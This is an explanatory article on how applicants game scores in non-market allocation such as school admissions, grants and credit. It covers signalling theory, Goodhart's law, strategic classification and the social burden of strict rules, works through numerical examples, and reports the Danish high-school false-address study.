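# Gaming of scores and signals when scarce goods are allocated

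## What counts as gaming a signal?

In the economics of allocation, gaming is effort that raises a person's score on some public measure without making them more deserving of what the score determines. In *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) mention parents who give a false address to get a child into a better school, firms that under-report their headcount to escape legal duties, and doctors who manipulate their patients' priority on transplant lists. Economists also call this manipulation, falsification or misrepresentation. Computer scientists study much the same problem as strategic classification, the design of algorithms that classify people who know they are being classified and can alter their data.

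The problem arises when someone has to allocate a scarce good without selling it. An auction for university places would admit whoever could pay most, which is seldom what a university wants. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta, institutions may rule out prices, or payments may do a poor job of identifying who deserves the good. Charging applicants also makes little sense when the good is itself money, as with a grant or a benefit. The allocator can't directly observe the quality it cares about, so it uses a score based on data about the applicants.

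Two examples will recur below. A university wants to admit well-prepared students but sees only their test results. A student can pay a coach to drill the format of the admissions test, including its typical traps and the best order in which to attempt the questions, and so get a better result without becoming any readier for university work. Similarly, a research funder wants promising projects but sees only written proposals. A researcher can spend three more weeks polishing the prose and exaggerating the expected impact without improving the project. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) also uses the example of research funding, where peer review turns into a contest in inflating claims when the stakes are high and hardly anyone checks long-term impact.

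### Types, scores and costs

In economics, an agent is anyone who makes a choice in a model. The agent's *type*, written θ, is the quality that the allocator wants to reward. The agent knows θ, but the allocator sees only the *score* or *signal*, x. An agent who does no gaming gets a *natural score*. Most of the models here set the natural score equal to θ, so if nobody gamed the test, it would reveal θ exactly. Real tests are noisier. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, the natural score only correlates with the value of giving that agent a prize. A test can also be bad because it measures the wrong thing, but that is a separate problem from gaming.

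The simplest cost function, which Li and Qiu use, charges a flat rate for every point above the natural score:

cost = c · max(x − θ, 0)

Here c is the *cost of gaming*, the cost of one extra point in units of the prize's value. If c is 0.05, each point costs a twentieth of what a university place is worth to the student, and no student would add more than 20 points, even to guarantee a place. In general the limit is 1/c points. Anyone can lower their score at no cost by leaving questions blank, though few people would want to. When applicants for public housing under-report their income, they too are raising their score, because the score in programmes for the poor measures need.

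Perez-Richet and Skreta include in c technical costs, the psychological discomfort of lying, and the penalties an agent expects if caught. The cost per point can also vary. It rises with each further point for a student who memorises harder and harder problems, and falls for a manufacturer that has already installed software to cheat an emissions test. The flat rate lies between these two cases and is more a simplifying assumption than a finding.

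Agents also differ in *gaming ability*, g, which is how easily they can raise the score. With a flat rate c, g can be taken to be 1/c. The term comes from Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), and they develop it in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2021). In their equations, a student who games a lot because coaching is cheap behaves exactly like one who games a lot because the place matters more to them, so g can stand for skill, money or desire.

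An *allocation rule* is the announced relation between scores and the chance of a prize, or the size of the prize if it is something like a scholarship. Under a *cut-off rule*, everyone at or above a set score gets a prize and nobody else does. Suppose the university has room for exactly the students with natural scores of 70 or more, sets the cut-off at 70, and c is 0.05 for everybody. A student with a natural score of 65 will gain the missing five points, because doing so takes only a quarter of what the place is worth. Everyone else with a natural score from 50 up to 70 will also make up the difference. Too many students now qualify, so the university has to raise the cut-off to 90 to make the numbers fit. Only students with natural scores of 70 or more can reach 90 without giving up more than the place is worth.

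The same students get in as if nobody had gamed, but those between 70 and 90 have spent effort on gaming. That effort is *waste*, meaning effort that benefits nobody once the allocator has handed out the prizes. Now add one student with a natural score of 60 and a very good, very cheap coach, so that each point costs only 0.02. Gaining thirty points costs this student 0.6 of the prize's value, so it is worth doing, and somebody with a natural score just above 70 loses a place. This is *misallocation*, which occurs when a prize goes to a lower type than someone who gets nothing.

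Under a *gaming-proof rule*, no agent gains by raising the score above its natural level. With flat-rate costs, the chance of a prize can therefore never rise by more than c per point. A cut-off fails this test because the chance jumps from zero to one at a single score, so somebody just below that score can always gain by raising theirs to reach it. *Commitment* is the allocator's power to keep to an announced rule even when the resulting scores give it a reason to change the rule. Suppose the university announces that test scores will count for little. Students stop paying coaches, their scores return to their natural levels, and the admissions office then has a strong reason to rely heavily on them after all. If students expect this, the announcement achieves nothing.

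The papers use the same letter for different quantities (η is a student's natural score in one and the price of a point in another), so a translation between their notations may help.

| Here | Frankel and Kartik (2021) | Li and Qiu | Perez-Richet and Skreta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, θ | natural action, η | type, θ | worth, w, which even the agent does not know |
| Natural score | natural action, η | type, θ | natural score, s |
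| Score, x | action, x | signal, s | altered score, t |
| Cost of gaming, c | each point costs more than the last | η, the same for everyone | a general function of s and t |
| Gaming ability, g | γ, varies between agents | no variation | inverse of a scaling factor on the cost |
| Allocation rule | Y(x) = βx + β₀ | y, a chance of a prize | α(t), a chance of a prize |

### Two senses of "orthogonal"

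Describing gaming as "orthogonal to merit" conflates a causal claim with a statistical one.

The causal claim is that the effort does not change the type. For example, three weeks of polishing do not improve the research project. Frankel and Kartik build this into their model by treating the effort as pure "gaming", which produces nothing the allocator wants and gives no reason to treat the agent differently. The definition used here includes this claim, so effort is not gaming to the extent that it changes the type.

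The statistical claim is that gaming ability and type are unrelated across the population, so the university would learn nothing about how well prepared a student is from knowing how easily the student can add points. This claim can't be settled by definition. It can easily be false while the causal claim is true, and Frankel and Kartik think it often is. Among students, the correlation is positive because richer families tend to provide both better schooling and better coaches. They suspect a negative correlation among sellers who buy fake reviews on a shopping platform, because a seller with few scruples about reviews may also skimp on the product's quality. Perez-Richet and Skreta suggest that the sign of the correlation depends on what the score measures. Gaming may get easier as natural scores rise if the score reflects aptitude, and harder if it reflects hardship.

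*Stakes and Signals*, a working paper, compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthy students were buying preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did in college. This may be because whatever allows a student to prepare well for a test also helps at university.

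If so, a university might reasonably want to reward some of it. Frankel and Kartik say of their own examples that the ability to study for a test could matter for later courses, and that an allocator could care about g as well as θ. What counts as the type, and therefore what counts as gaming, depends on what the allocator is trying to find.

### Spence's signalling

The best-known model of costly signals comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the model, an employer cannot tell how productive applicants are at the time of hiring. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education adds nothing to what either group produces, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education produces 2, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

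No worker then has a reason to choose any amount of schooling other than zero or y*. A less productive worker chooses zero if a wage of 1 exceeds 2 − y*, which means y* is above 1. A more productive worker chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 exceeds 1, which means y* is below 2. So for any y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the schooling, which confirms the employer's belief. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*. The employer can tell exactly how productive each worker is, even though the schooling taught nobody anything useful.

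Signalling this information uses up resources. An education requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 but wastes more. If the groups are of equal size, an employer who ignored education would pay everybody the average, 1.5, and both groups would be better off than under any separating equilibrium in the example. For half a century, researchers paid surprisingly little attention to how much signalling wastes in general. Frankel and Kartik (2026) calculate this in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* for a model with a continuous range of types. In the textbook case, signalling wastes exactly half of what agents would gain if they could prove their type without using any resources.

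Spence's result depends on education costing less for more productive workers. If it cost both groups y, no value of y* could lead one group to get the education and the other to skip it. Both groups might still get it, though. Spence shows that a job requirement can persist even when it conveys no information, because anyone who skipped it would take a pay cut.

Li and Qiu name two differences between Spence's market and gaming. In Spence's market, only effort makes a worker's type visible, whereas a student's score would show their preparation if nobody put effort into gaming it, and that effort only hides the preparation. Spence's employers also pay each worker a wage that matches their type, while a university or funder has a limited number of prizes, so one applicant's gain is another's loss.

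In Spence's model better types find the signal easier to send, and the same can be true in a gaming model, so this is only partly a third difference between them. When c is the same for everyone, a student with a natural score of 80 needs ten points to reach 90 and a student with a natural score of 60 needs thirty. The stronger student's head start means less effort, which is why the cut-off of 90 in the example above picked the right people. Separation breaks down once gaming ability varies, because the university can then no longer tell a high θ from a high g. How much information it loses is a question for later.

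### Free lies, hard evidence and real improvement

Gaming covers the cases where c is above zero but finite. When c is zero, lying is free, which is the usual assumption in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information. If an application form only asked researchers to tick a box saying that their project was excellent, every applicant would tick it and the funder would learn nothing. When c is infinite, the score is hard evidence, which nobody can forge. As Li and Qiu describe it, an older literature on partial verification considers only these two extremes, treating any given lie as either free or impossible.

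Since c is in units of the prize, the same document can have a high c for one prize and a low c for another. Spence made a similar point. He distinguished signals, which people can alter, from "indices" such as age, which they cannot, and said that a signal becomes an index when altering it would cost more than it could bring in. His example was home ownership in the loan market. By the same logic, a certificate that is safe evidence for a summer job may not be safe evidence for a surgeon's post, even if forging it costs the same.

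In practice, gaming is hardest to distinguish from real improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) separates the two in a model. Each agent has several measurable features and can raise any of them with a fixed amount of effort per unit, while lowering them takes no effort. Some features are classed as improvement and the rest as gaming. The algorithm classifies agents using the values of all their features after this effort, but an agent's true qualification depends on the new values of the improvement features and the starting values of the gaming features. For the student, algebra would be an improvement feature and familiarity with the test's common traps would be a gaming feature. For the researcher, a pilot study might count as improvement and a better-sounding abstract as gaming.

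Tutoring usually does a bit of both, and a test score doesn't show how much came from each. Spence wrote that education in his model could also be partly productive, but that if it were too productive relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and employers might no longer be able to use it to tell workers apart.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about scores that people have a reason to raise is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was talking about the money supply. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published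 the following year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She used exam grades as an example. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second, the less that grade distinguishes between them.

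The literature on allocation uses both versions. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, apply the original to the algorithms that decide who gets consumer credit, and Perez-Richet and Skreta quote the popular one. The popular version makes a much stronger claim. In the university example, a score of 90 once meant a type of 90. After the cut-off has risen to 90, the same score can mean any type from 70 to 90, so the old regularity has collapsed, as Goodhart said. But as long as raising a score by a point is equally hard for every student, the university still admits exactly the students it wanted, and the score is as good a measure for that purpose as it was before.

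## What does gaming cost, and who pays?

When the university raised its cut-off from 70 to 90, it still admitted the students it wanted, but some of them paid a lot for a place they would have got anyway. A simpler version of the example lets us work out how much they paid.

Suppose 1,000 students apply for 200 places, and their types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A place is worth 1 to every student. Scores before gaming now range from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, so the earlier cost of 0.05 per point becomes c = 5, where c is the cost of raising a score by the full range. If nobody gamed, the university would set its cut-off at 0.8 and admit the top fifth.

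### When everyone can game equally well

With c = 10, no student will raise their score by more than 1/c, or 0.1, so a cut-off of k admits everyone with a type of at least k − 0.1. The top 200 have types of at least 0.8, so the cut-off has to rise to 0.9 to admit only them.

The right students still get the places. The 100 above 0.9 lose nothing, but the 100 between 0.8 and 0.9 have to raise their scores to 0.9, and each loses 10 × (0.9 − θ) in doing so. That loss is almost nothing just below 0.9, half the value of a place at 0.85 and the full value at 0.8. The average loss is half the value of a place, so together they lose the value of 50 places. The university has 200 places to give, so gaming destroys a quarter of their total value.

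| Cost of gaming, c | Longest climb worth making | Cut-off | What winners pay | Share of the prizes' value burnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | a quarter |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 to 1 | a half |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 1 | three quarters |

At c = 5, students can raise their scores by 0.2, so the cut-off rises to 1.0 and all 200 winners have to game. They again lose half the value of a place on average, for a total loss equal to 100 of the 200 places. At c = 2.5, the cut-off is 1.2, higher than anyone's natural score. Even the best student has to gain 0.2 and loses half the value of a place by doing so, while the weakest winner still loses all of it. The average loss is three quarters of the value.

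Gaming wastes more effort in total when each point takes less effort to gain. The weakest winner always has to spend effort worth the full value of a place, because otherwise somebody slightly weaker could profitably do the same. Stronger students spend less because they have a head start, but a head start saves less effort when points are easier to gain. A student at 0.9 is 0.1 ahead of a student at 0.8, which saves the stronger student effort worth a whole place when c = 10, but only a quarter of a place when c = 2.5. As c approaches zero, the winners together spend effort worth nearly the full value of the places.

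Students in the example know the cut-off exactly, so nobody games and then loses. In practice many people do, including researchers whose grant applications fail, and the example leaves out what they spend. The example also assumes a test with no maximum score. If the maximum were 1, the cut-off could not be 1.2, and the university would have to break ties among the many students who scored 1.

### When only some people can game

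Suppose that half the students have c = 5 and the other half can't game at all, perhaps because no coach works near them. Each half has 50 students in every tenth of the range of types. At a cut-off of k, students who can game get in if their type is at least k − 0.2, and students who can't get in if their type is at least k. The number admitted is therefore 500 × (1 − k + 0.2) + 500 × (1 − k). Setting this equal to 200 gives k = 0.9, the same cut-off as when everyone had c = 10.

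This time some places go to the wrong people. All 150 gamers from 0.7 up get in, but only 50 of the others do. The 50 gamers between 0.7 and 0.8 take places from 50 better students between 0.8 and 0.9, so a quarter of the places are misallocated. The 100 gamers between 0.7 and 0.9 also spend an average of half a place's value each on gaming, which wastes the value of 50 places, or another quarter.

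| Students | Type | Number | Without gaming | With gaming | Total change, in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can game | 0.7 to 0.8 | 50 | lose | win, paying 0.75 on average | +12.5 |
| Can game | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | win | win, paying 0.25 on average | −12.5 |
| Can game | above 0.9 | 50 | win | win, paying nothing | 0 |
| Cannot game | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | win | lose | −50 |
| Cannot game | above 0.9 | 50 | win | win, paying nothing | 0 |

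The gamers as a group gain nothing. They win 50 extra places but use up resources worth 50 places on gaming, so the weaker gamers' gains equal what the stronger ones lose by now having to game. The whole loss, worth 50 places, falls on students who can't game. The exact balance is specific to this example, but counting only who got in always overstates gamers' gains.

Whether the misallocation or the waste is worse depends on how much the university cares about types. The students who get in wrongly have an average type of 0.75 and those they displace 0.85, so the average type of an admitted student drops only from 0.9 to 0.875. In Li and Qiu's model, the allocator puts a weight of α on the winners' types and 1 − α on the applicants' own welfare. In this example, the misallocation outweighs the waste only if α is above 10/11. Anyone who judges the system only by how good its winners are,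 including the allocator, will therefore miss most of the damage.

Gaming can also hurt people outside the competition. Perez-Richet and Skreta mention a German scandal in which transplant providers manipulated the allocation of livers. Organ donation then fell by 20% to 40%, so the gaming reduced the number of organs available. They also cite evidence that dishonest behaviour spreads.

### Accuracy and the burden on qualified people

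Research on strategic classification began with a concern for accuracy. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. The two are correlated, but parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

They model this as a game with two players. The first, Jury, publishes a classifier, a rule f that accepts or rejects every possible set of features. The second, Contestant, sees the rule and may change features x into features y at a cost of c(x, y). Jury's payoff is the probability that the decision on the altered features matches the correct decision on the original ones. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, less the cost, and so makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. (In the university example the gap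 between winning and losing is 1, hence the limit of 1/c.)

What Jury should do depends on the shape of the cost. Hardt and colleagues get their main result for *separable* costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

so that the cost is just the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old. Buying books fits this, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. With separable costs Jury can do as well as possible with a simple cut-off on c₂, which means scoring people by how expensive their features are to acquire. Any other way of weighing the features gains nothing, since Contestant could move at no cost to the cheapest set of features that the rule accepts.

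To find the right cut-off, the algorithm takes a sample of people whose correct classification Jury knows and works out the highest cut-off each could profitably reach. It then counts the errors each of these cut-offs would produce if everyone who could profitably reach it did so, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. In the university example, this amounts to raising the cut-off by 1/c.

Other costs can make the problem much harder. Every set of features that Jury accepts attracts everyone who can reach it at low cost, so Jury can't decide on one set without considering the rest. Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard in general, which means that no fast method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption about computational complexity, no fast method can find even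 a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and their guess at the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong.

Jury's payoff doesn't include Contestant's costs, though. With c = 10 for everybody, a cut-off of 0.9 gives Jury a perfect result despite 50 places' worth of wasted effort. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) makes the same point about private employers. An employer who cares only about the quality of the people hired is indifferent between two rules that hire the same people, even if only one of them imposes costs on applicants.

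*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures what this leaves out. It defines the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that a qualified person would have to incur to be accepted. Someone who already meets the rule's standard counts as zero, and someone who would rather give up still counts at the full cost. The paper proves that if an institution makes its rule more accurate than one that ignores gaming, it also raises the social burden.

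The reason is easier to see in an example without the limit of 200 places. A professional body can certify as many people as it likes and wants to certify everyone with a type of 0.8 or more. There are again 1,000 candidates, and c is 10 for all of them.

| Cut-off | Unqualified people certified | Spent by the unqualified | Spent by the qualified | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
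| 0.85 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.25 |

(Spending is in units of the certificate's value, and the burden is an average over the 200 qualified people.)

The total amount that people spend on gaming is the same in every row, because at any cut-off the 100 people just below it spend half the value of a certificate on average. A stricter cut-off only changes who these people are. At 0.8 they are all unqualified, so their spending may be less of a concern. At 0.9 they are all qualified, and the professional body gets its perfect accuracy by making these honest candidates spend on gaming.

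Milli and colleagues conclude that institutions should often choose a rule between very strict and very lax. One of their examples is an organisation allocating aid after a natural disaster. The people who qualify are the least able to meet demanding requirements, so a very strict rule would be cruel, but a very lax one would let people who game it use up the aid. This seems right, but a university with 200 places doesn't have that option, because 250 students would qualify at a cut-off of 0.85 and it would need some other way to turn 50 of them away.

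The proof assumes what Milli and colleagues call *outcome monotonicity*. People can change their features at no cost if they end up looking no better overall, but looking better has a cost. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, object that features often can't be traded this way. For example, a student can't swap a worse record of extracurricular activities for a higher test score. They say their own results are similar in character, though they don't use the assumption.

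### Unequal burdens

A stricter rule can also widen the gap in burden between groups. Milli and colleagues show this with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, where lenders typically require 58 for their best rates. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If gaining a point is equally burdensome for everybody, then raising the lender's cut-off by one point adds the same burden to every reliable borrower below it. A larger share of reliable black borrowers are below it, so their average burden rises faster.

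The data support only the first half of this argument, the difference in borrowers' scores. Milli and colleagues assumed what it costs a borrower to gain a point and didn't observe anybody paying it. Given that assumption, the widening gap follows by arithmetic.

The gap also appears when two groups have identical scores but one has a higher cost per point. If its cost is κ times the other's, the gap is κ − 1 times the lower-cost group's burden. In the table above, with a cut-off of 0.9, a group with c = 20 would have a burden of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Some of its qualified members would give up, because raising a score by more than 0.05 isn't worth it at that cost.

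Hu and colleagues study an institution that must apply one rule to two such groups, where group A can game more easily than group B. Each group has a cut-off that would classify it perfectly, which lies above the true standard by as much as its members would find it worthwhile to raise their scores. In the example with 500 gamers and 500 others, the perfect cut-off is 1.0 for the gamers and 0.8 for everyone else. Any sensible single cut-off lies between the two, so it is too low for group A and too high for group B. All mistaken acceptances are therefore in group A, and all mistaken rejections are in group B.

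Moving the cut-off doesn't remove these errors. At 0.8 the university would wrongly accept 100 gamers, at 1.0 it would wrongly reject 100 of the others, and at 0.9 it would make 50 mistakes of each kind. An institution that only counted errors would have no reason to prefer any of these cut-offs, although the students would. Hu and colleagues prove that the institution is indifferent whenever types are uniform, costs are linear, the groups are the same size and the two kinds of error are equally bad. If each further point costs less than the last, the institution chooses the cut-off that makes no mistakes in group B. If each costs more, it chooses the one that makes no mistakes in group A.

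### Subsidies that backfire

Helping the disadvantaged group to game is an obvious remedy, but it can increase the waste. In the university example, free coaching might bring everyone to c = 5. The cut-off would then rise to 1.0 and the misallocation would disappear, but the waste would double, from a quarter of the value of the places to a half. The coached students would on average be no better off, because as a group they would win 100 places instead of 50 but waste the value of 50 places on gaming. Those between 0.8 and 0.9 would gain, while those above 0.9, who used to get in without gaming, would now have to game. The original gamers would lose the value of 50 places.

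In an example from Hu and colleagues, a subsidy is worse still, because it harms some people in both groups and helps nobody in either. The true standard is 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B, to allow for past disadvantage that can depress scores. Types in both groups are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The cost of going from x to y is 8(√y − √x) + (y − x) for group A and 12(√y − √x) for group B. The institution can accept any number of people.

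Without a subsidy, the institution does best with a cut-off of about 0.398. It then makes no errors in group B but wrongly admits members of group A with types between 0.272 and 0.4. With a subsidy, the institution chooses to pay about 44% of group B's gaming costs and raises the cut-off to about 0.546. It then makes no errors in group A but wrongly rejects members of group B with types between 0.3 and 0.348. Errors fall from 6.4% of all applicants to 2.4%.

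The members of group B who still get in spend more on gaming than before, even with the subsidy. A member with a type of 0.35 used to spend about 0.47 of the prize's value and now spends about 0.99. A member with a type of 0.4 used to spend nothing and now spends about 0.71. Members of group A face the same higher cut-off without a subsidy. Only the institution gains, because subsidizing group B's gaming makes a strict rule more attractive to it.

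Hu and colleagues don't claim that subsidies always do this. The harm comes from the higher cut-off, so an institution could avoid it by committing to keep its rule unchanged when it introduces the subsidy. An institution with a fixed number of places can't do this, because more people would qualify than it could take. Hu and colleagues also show that in some cases both groups and the institution would prefer that nobody could game.

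Another option is to subsidise real improvement instead of gaming. In the model of *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), people can either manipulate their features or use *recourse*, a real change that would earn them a favourable decision. A subsidy lowers the cost of recourse but not of manipulation. Once the subsidy is large enough, increasing it further narrows the gap between groups in how many people take up recourse. Under some conditions the institution also benefits. The effect of subsidising a coaching programme therefore depends heavily on whether it teaches algebra or test tricks.

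### A fixed number of places

Most work on strategic classification assumes that the institution can accept as many people as it likes. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, point out that this isn't true of many of the field's common examples, such as university admission. If every applicant improves, the university still has the same number of places, so admission depends on an applicant's rank.

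In Liu and colleagues' model, an applicant's score is the product of skill and a function of effort. The cost of effort is the same for everybody, and each further bit costs more than the last. The university announces a chance of admission for each rank. Liu and colleagues prove that, whatever chances it announces, in equilibrium each applicant has the same chance of admission as if nobody had made any effort.

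The university with c = 10 for everyone was an example of this. Hardt's Jury has to anticipate gaming and raise the cut-off deliberately, but when the number of places is fixed, competition among the applicants raises it. The amount of effort is set like the price in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid. Successful applicants do just enough that overtaking them is not worthwhile for the best of the unsuccessful ones. In the example, the student just below 0.8 would be willing to climb to just below 0.9, so the winners have to reach 0.9.

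Liu and colleagues assume that the university wants high scores, including the part due to effort, so they see some benefit in a rule that makes applicants work harder. If the effort goes only into test tricks, that benefit disappears, but the effort is still a burden on applicants. Their results on applicants' welfare hold either way. Applicants are best off when effort makes no difference to their chances, and drawing winners at random from a wider group of high scorers reduces the pressure on them.

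Ranks stay the same only if everybody gets the same return on effort. Liu and colleagues also consider two groups of equally skilled applicants, where one group's better environment gives it higher scores for the same skill and effort. Suppose the worse environment reduces scores by a fifth, skill is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the groups are the same size and the university takes the top fifth of applicants. Advantaged applicants then need a skill of about 0.71 to get in and disadvantaged applicants need about 0.89, so 29% of the first group and 11% of the second win places. Disadvantaged applicants who get in also have to work harder than equally skilled applicants from the advantaged group.

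### False addresses in Denmark

All of this is theory, apart from the credit scores and the spam reviews. *Playing the system* (Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on who games and who loses when a real allocation rule changes. It covers admission to Danish high schools, which students enter at about 16. Students list up to five schools by 1 March, and if too many put the same school first, a committee decides who gets in.

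Until 2011 the committees had only vague instructions, which mentioned distance among other things. From 2012 they had to rank applicants by travel time from home, and from 2017 by distance. The address came from the national population register, where anyone could quickly change theirs online. A student could now move up the queue for a popular school by registering at an aunt's flat near the school.

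Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues used records on 147,903 students who applied between 2009 and 2017. They measured whether each student changed address between 1 October and 1 March of the last year before high school. They compared the quarter of municipalities with the most demand for places, where a closer address was useful, with the rest, where it mostly wasn't, and checked how the difference between the two changed after the reform. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

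Moves by students without the rest of their household doubled, from 0.6% to 1.2%. Moves by several household members together didn't increase. The extra moves came mainly in the month before the deadline, and about half were to a home where a relative already lived. The rate didn't change among students two years away from high school, who had no reason to move yet.

A second reform makes it fairly clear that most of these students hadn't actually moved. In 2018 the municipality of Copenhagen began to require proof, such as a lease or a receipt for moving costs, before it would register a minor at a new address without a parent. The extra address changes there almost vanished. *Strategic residential location choice* uses registration records to show that some parents in Vienna also register their child at another address a few months before applying to a school.

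The average rise was 0.6 percentage points, but the gaming was concentrated among applicants who stood to gain from it. Among the fifth of applicants who lived furthest from their first choice, the rise was 1.9 points, and at some schools more than one student in ten in a year group had probably changed address to get in. The rise was also larger among richer families, at 0.9 points for students from the upper half of the local income distribution and 0.3 points for those from the lower half.

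Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues simulated the admission procedure without the moves that looked like manipulation, to find out who lost. Of the students who hadn't got into their first choice, 26% would have been offered a place there. These displaced students came disproportionately from poorer families, and they ended up at schools where the other students' average grades were 0.2 standard deviations lower than at their first choice. They were a small share of all applicants, since 83% enrolled at their first choice. The simulation's results are less certain than the increase in moves, because they depend on a guess about which individual moves were fake.

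In terms of the university example, this is a case of much misallocation and little waste. Registering at a relative's address takes a few minutes. There is some risk of a fine and the family's taxes or benefits may change, but in a survey, applicants from the areas with the strongest incentives thought the cost was low. Some 13% of those who answered had considered changing address to improve their chances, and 4% said they had done it. (Only 15% to 20% of the students who received the survey replied, so these percentages may not hold for applicants in general.)

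Cheap gaming led to enormous waste in the university example because students could always climb a little further, and had to. By contrast, once a student has registered an address next door to the school, there is nothing more to spend money on. Whether the family knows somebody who lives there seems to matter more.

Whether the outcome was bad for society depends partly on whether distance was a good criterion. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues concede that false addresses let in students from further away, which may weaken the incentive for families to buy homes near good schools. But using a false address was illegal and opaque, and poorer families did it less.

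## Why does a score say less when more depends on it?

When Danish schools began ranking applicants by how close they lived, the committee couldn't tell whether a student registered at a nearby address lived there or only had an aunt who did. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik study this problem in general. Their agents differ in both type and gaming ability, so a high score may come from either. The more an agent can gain from a high score, the more the scores reflect differences in gaming ability, and the less an observer can learn from them about type.

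### The linear case

Suppose a university gives every applicant a scholarship that rises with the test score:

y = βx + β₀

Here y is the size of the scholarship and β is the score's weight in the rule. If β is 1, each extra point adds one unit of money to the scholarship. If β is 0, everyone gets the same amount.

A student who raises the score from θ to x pays (x − θ)²/(2mg). Unlike the flat rate used so far, this makes each further point cost more than the last. The number m captures how manipulable the score is for everybody, and g is the student's own gaming ability. One more point brings in β and costs (x − θ)/(mg), so the student keeps going until the two are equal, which gives

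x = θ + mβg

Unlike under a cut-off rule, everyone with some gaming ability now games, including the very best students.

Take two students, and let m be 1. The first has a type of 70 and a gaming ability of 10, and the second has a type of 60 and a gaming ability of 30. When β is 0 they score 70 and 60. When β is 0.5 they both score 75, and the university can't tell them apart. When β is 1 they score 80 and 90, so the weaker student gets the larger scholarship.

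For a whole population, the squared correlation between score and type, R², measures how well the scores reveal types. It is the share of the variation in types that a straight-line prediction from the scores can explain. Suppose that θ and g are uncorrelated, with standard deviations σθ and σg. The gaming part of the score then has nothing to do with the type, so

Cov(x, θ) = σθ²

Var(x) = σθ² + m²β²σg²

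R² is the square of the covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

R² = σθ⁴ / (σθ² · (σθ² + m²β²σg²)) = 1 / (1 + κ²β²), where κ = mσg/σθ

Frankel and Kartik (2021) use κ (k in their paper) to summarise how susceptible an allocation problem is to manipulation. It is large if the score is easy to manipulate, if people differ a lot in gaming ability, or if they differ little in type. The table sets κ to 1 and assumes that types have a standard deviation of 10 points.

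| Weight on the score, β | R² of score and type | R² of score and gaming ability | Typical error in estimating a type, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8.9 |

If a university had no scores and guessed the average type for everyone, its typical error would be 10 points. At a weight of 2, the test is therefore nearly useless for finding well-prepared students, although it has become quite a good way to identify who can get coaching.

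Higher stakes have the same effect as a higher β. If students value each unit of scholarship twice as much, they add twice as many points, which is the same as doubling m.

### When gaming ability and type are related

Among students, θ and g are probably positively correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the correlation between score and type becomes

(1 + ρκβ) / √(1 + 2ρκβ + κ²β²)

R² still falls as β rises, but more slowly if ρ is positive. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, R² is 0.75 at β = 1 and 0.57 at β = 2. As β grows without limit, R² approaches ρ², which is 0.25. The score then measures almost only gaming ability, which is weak evidence of type.

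A negative correlation is much worse. Suppose ρ is −0.5, as it might be among online sellers who can buy fake reviews. R² is 0.25 at a weight of 1. At a weight of 2 it falls to zero, and a high rating is no longer evidence of a good product. At higher weights R² rises a little, but only because a high rating is now evidence of a bad product, and a shopper who understood this would do best to avoid the highest-rated products.

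### Why the better students can't separate themselves

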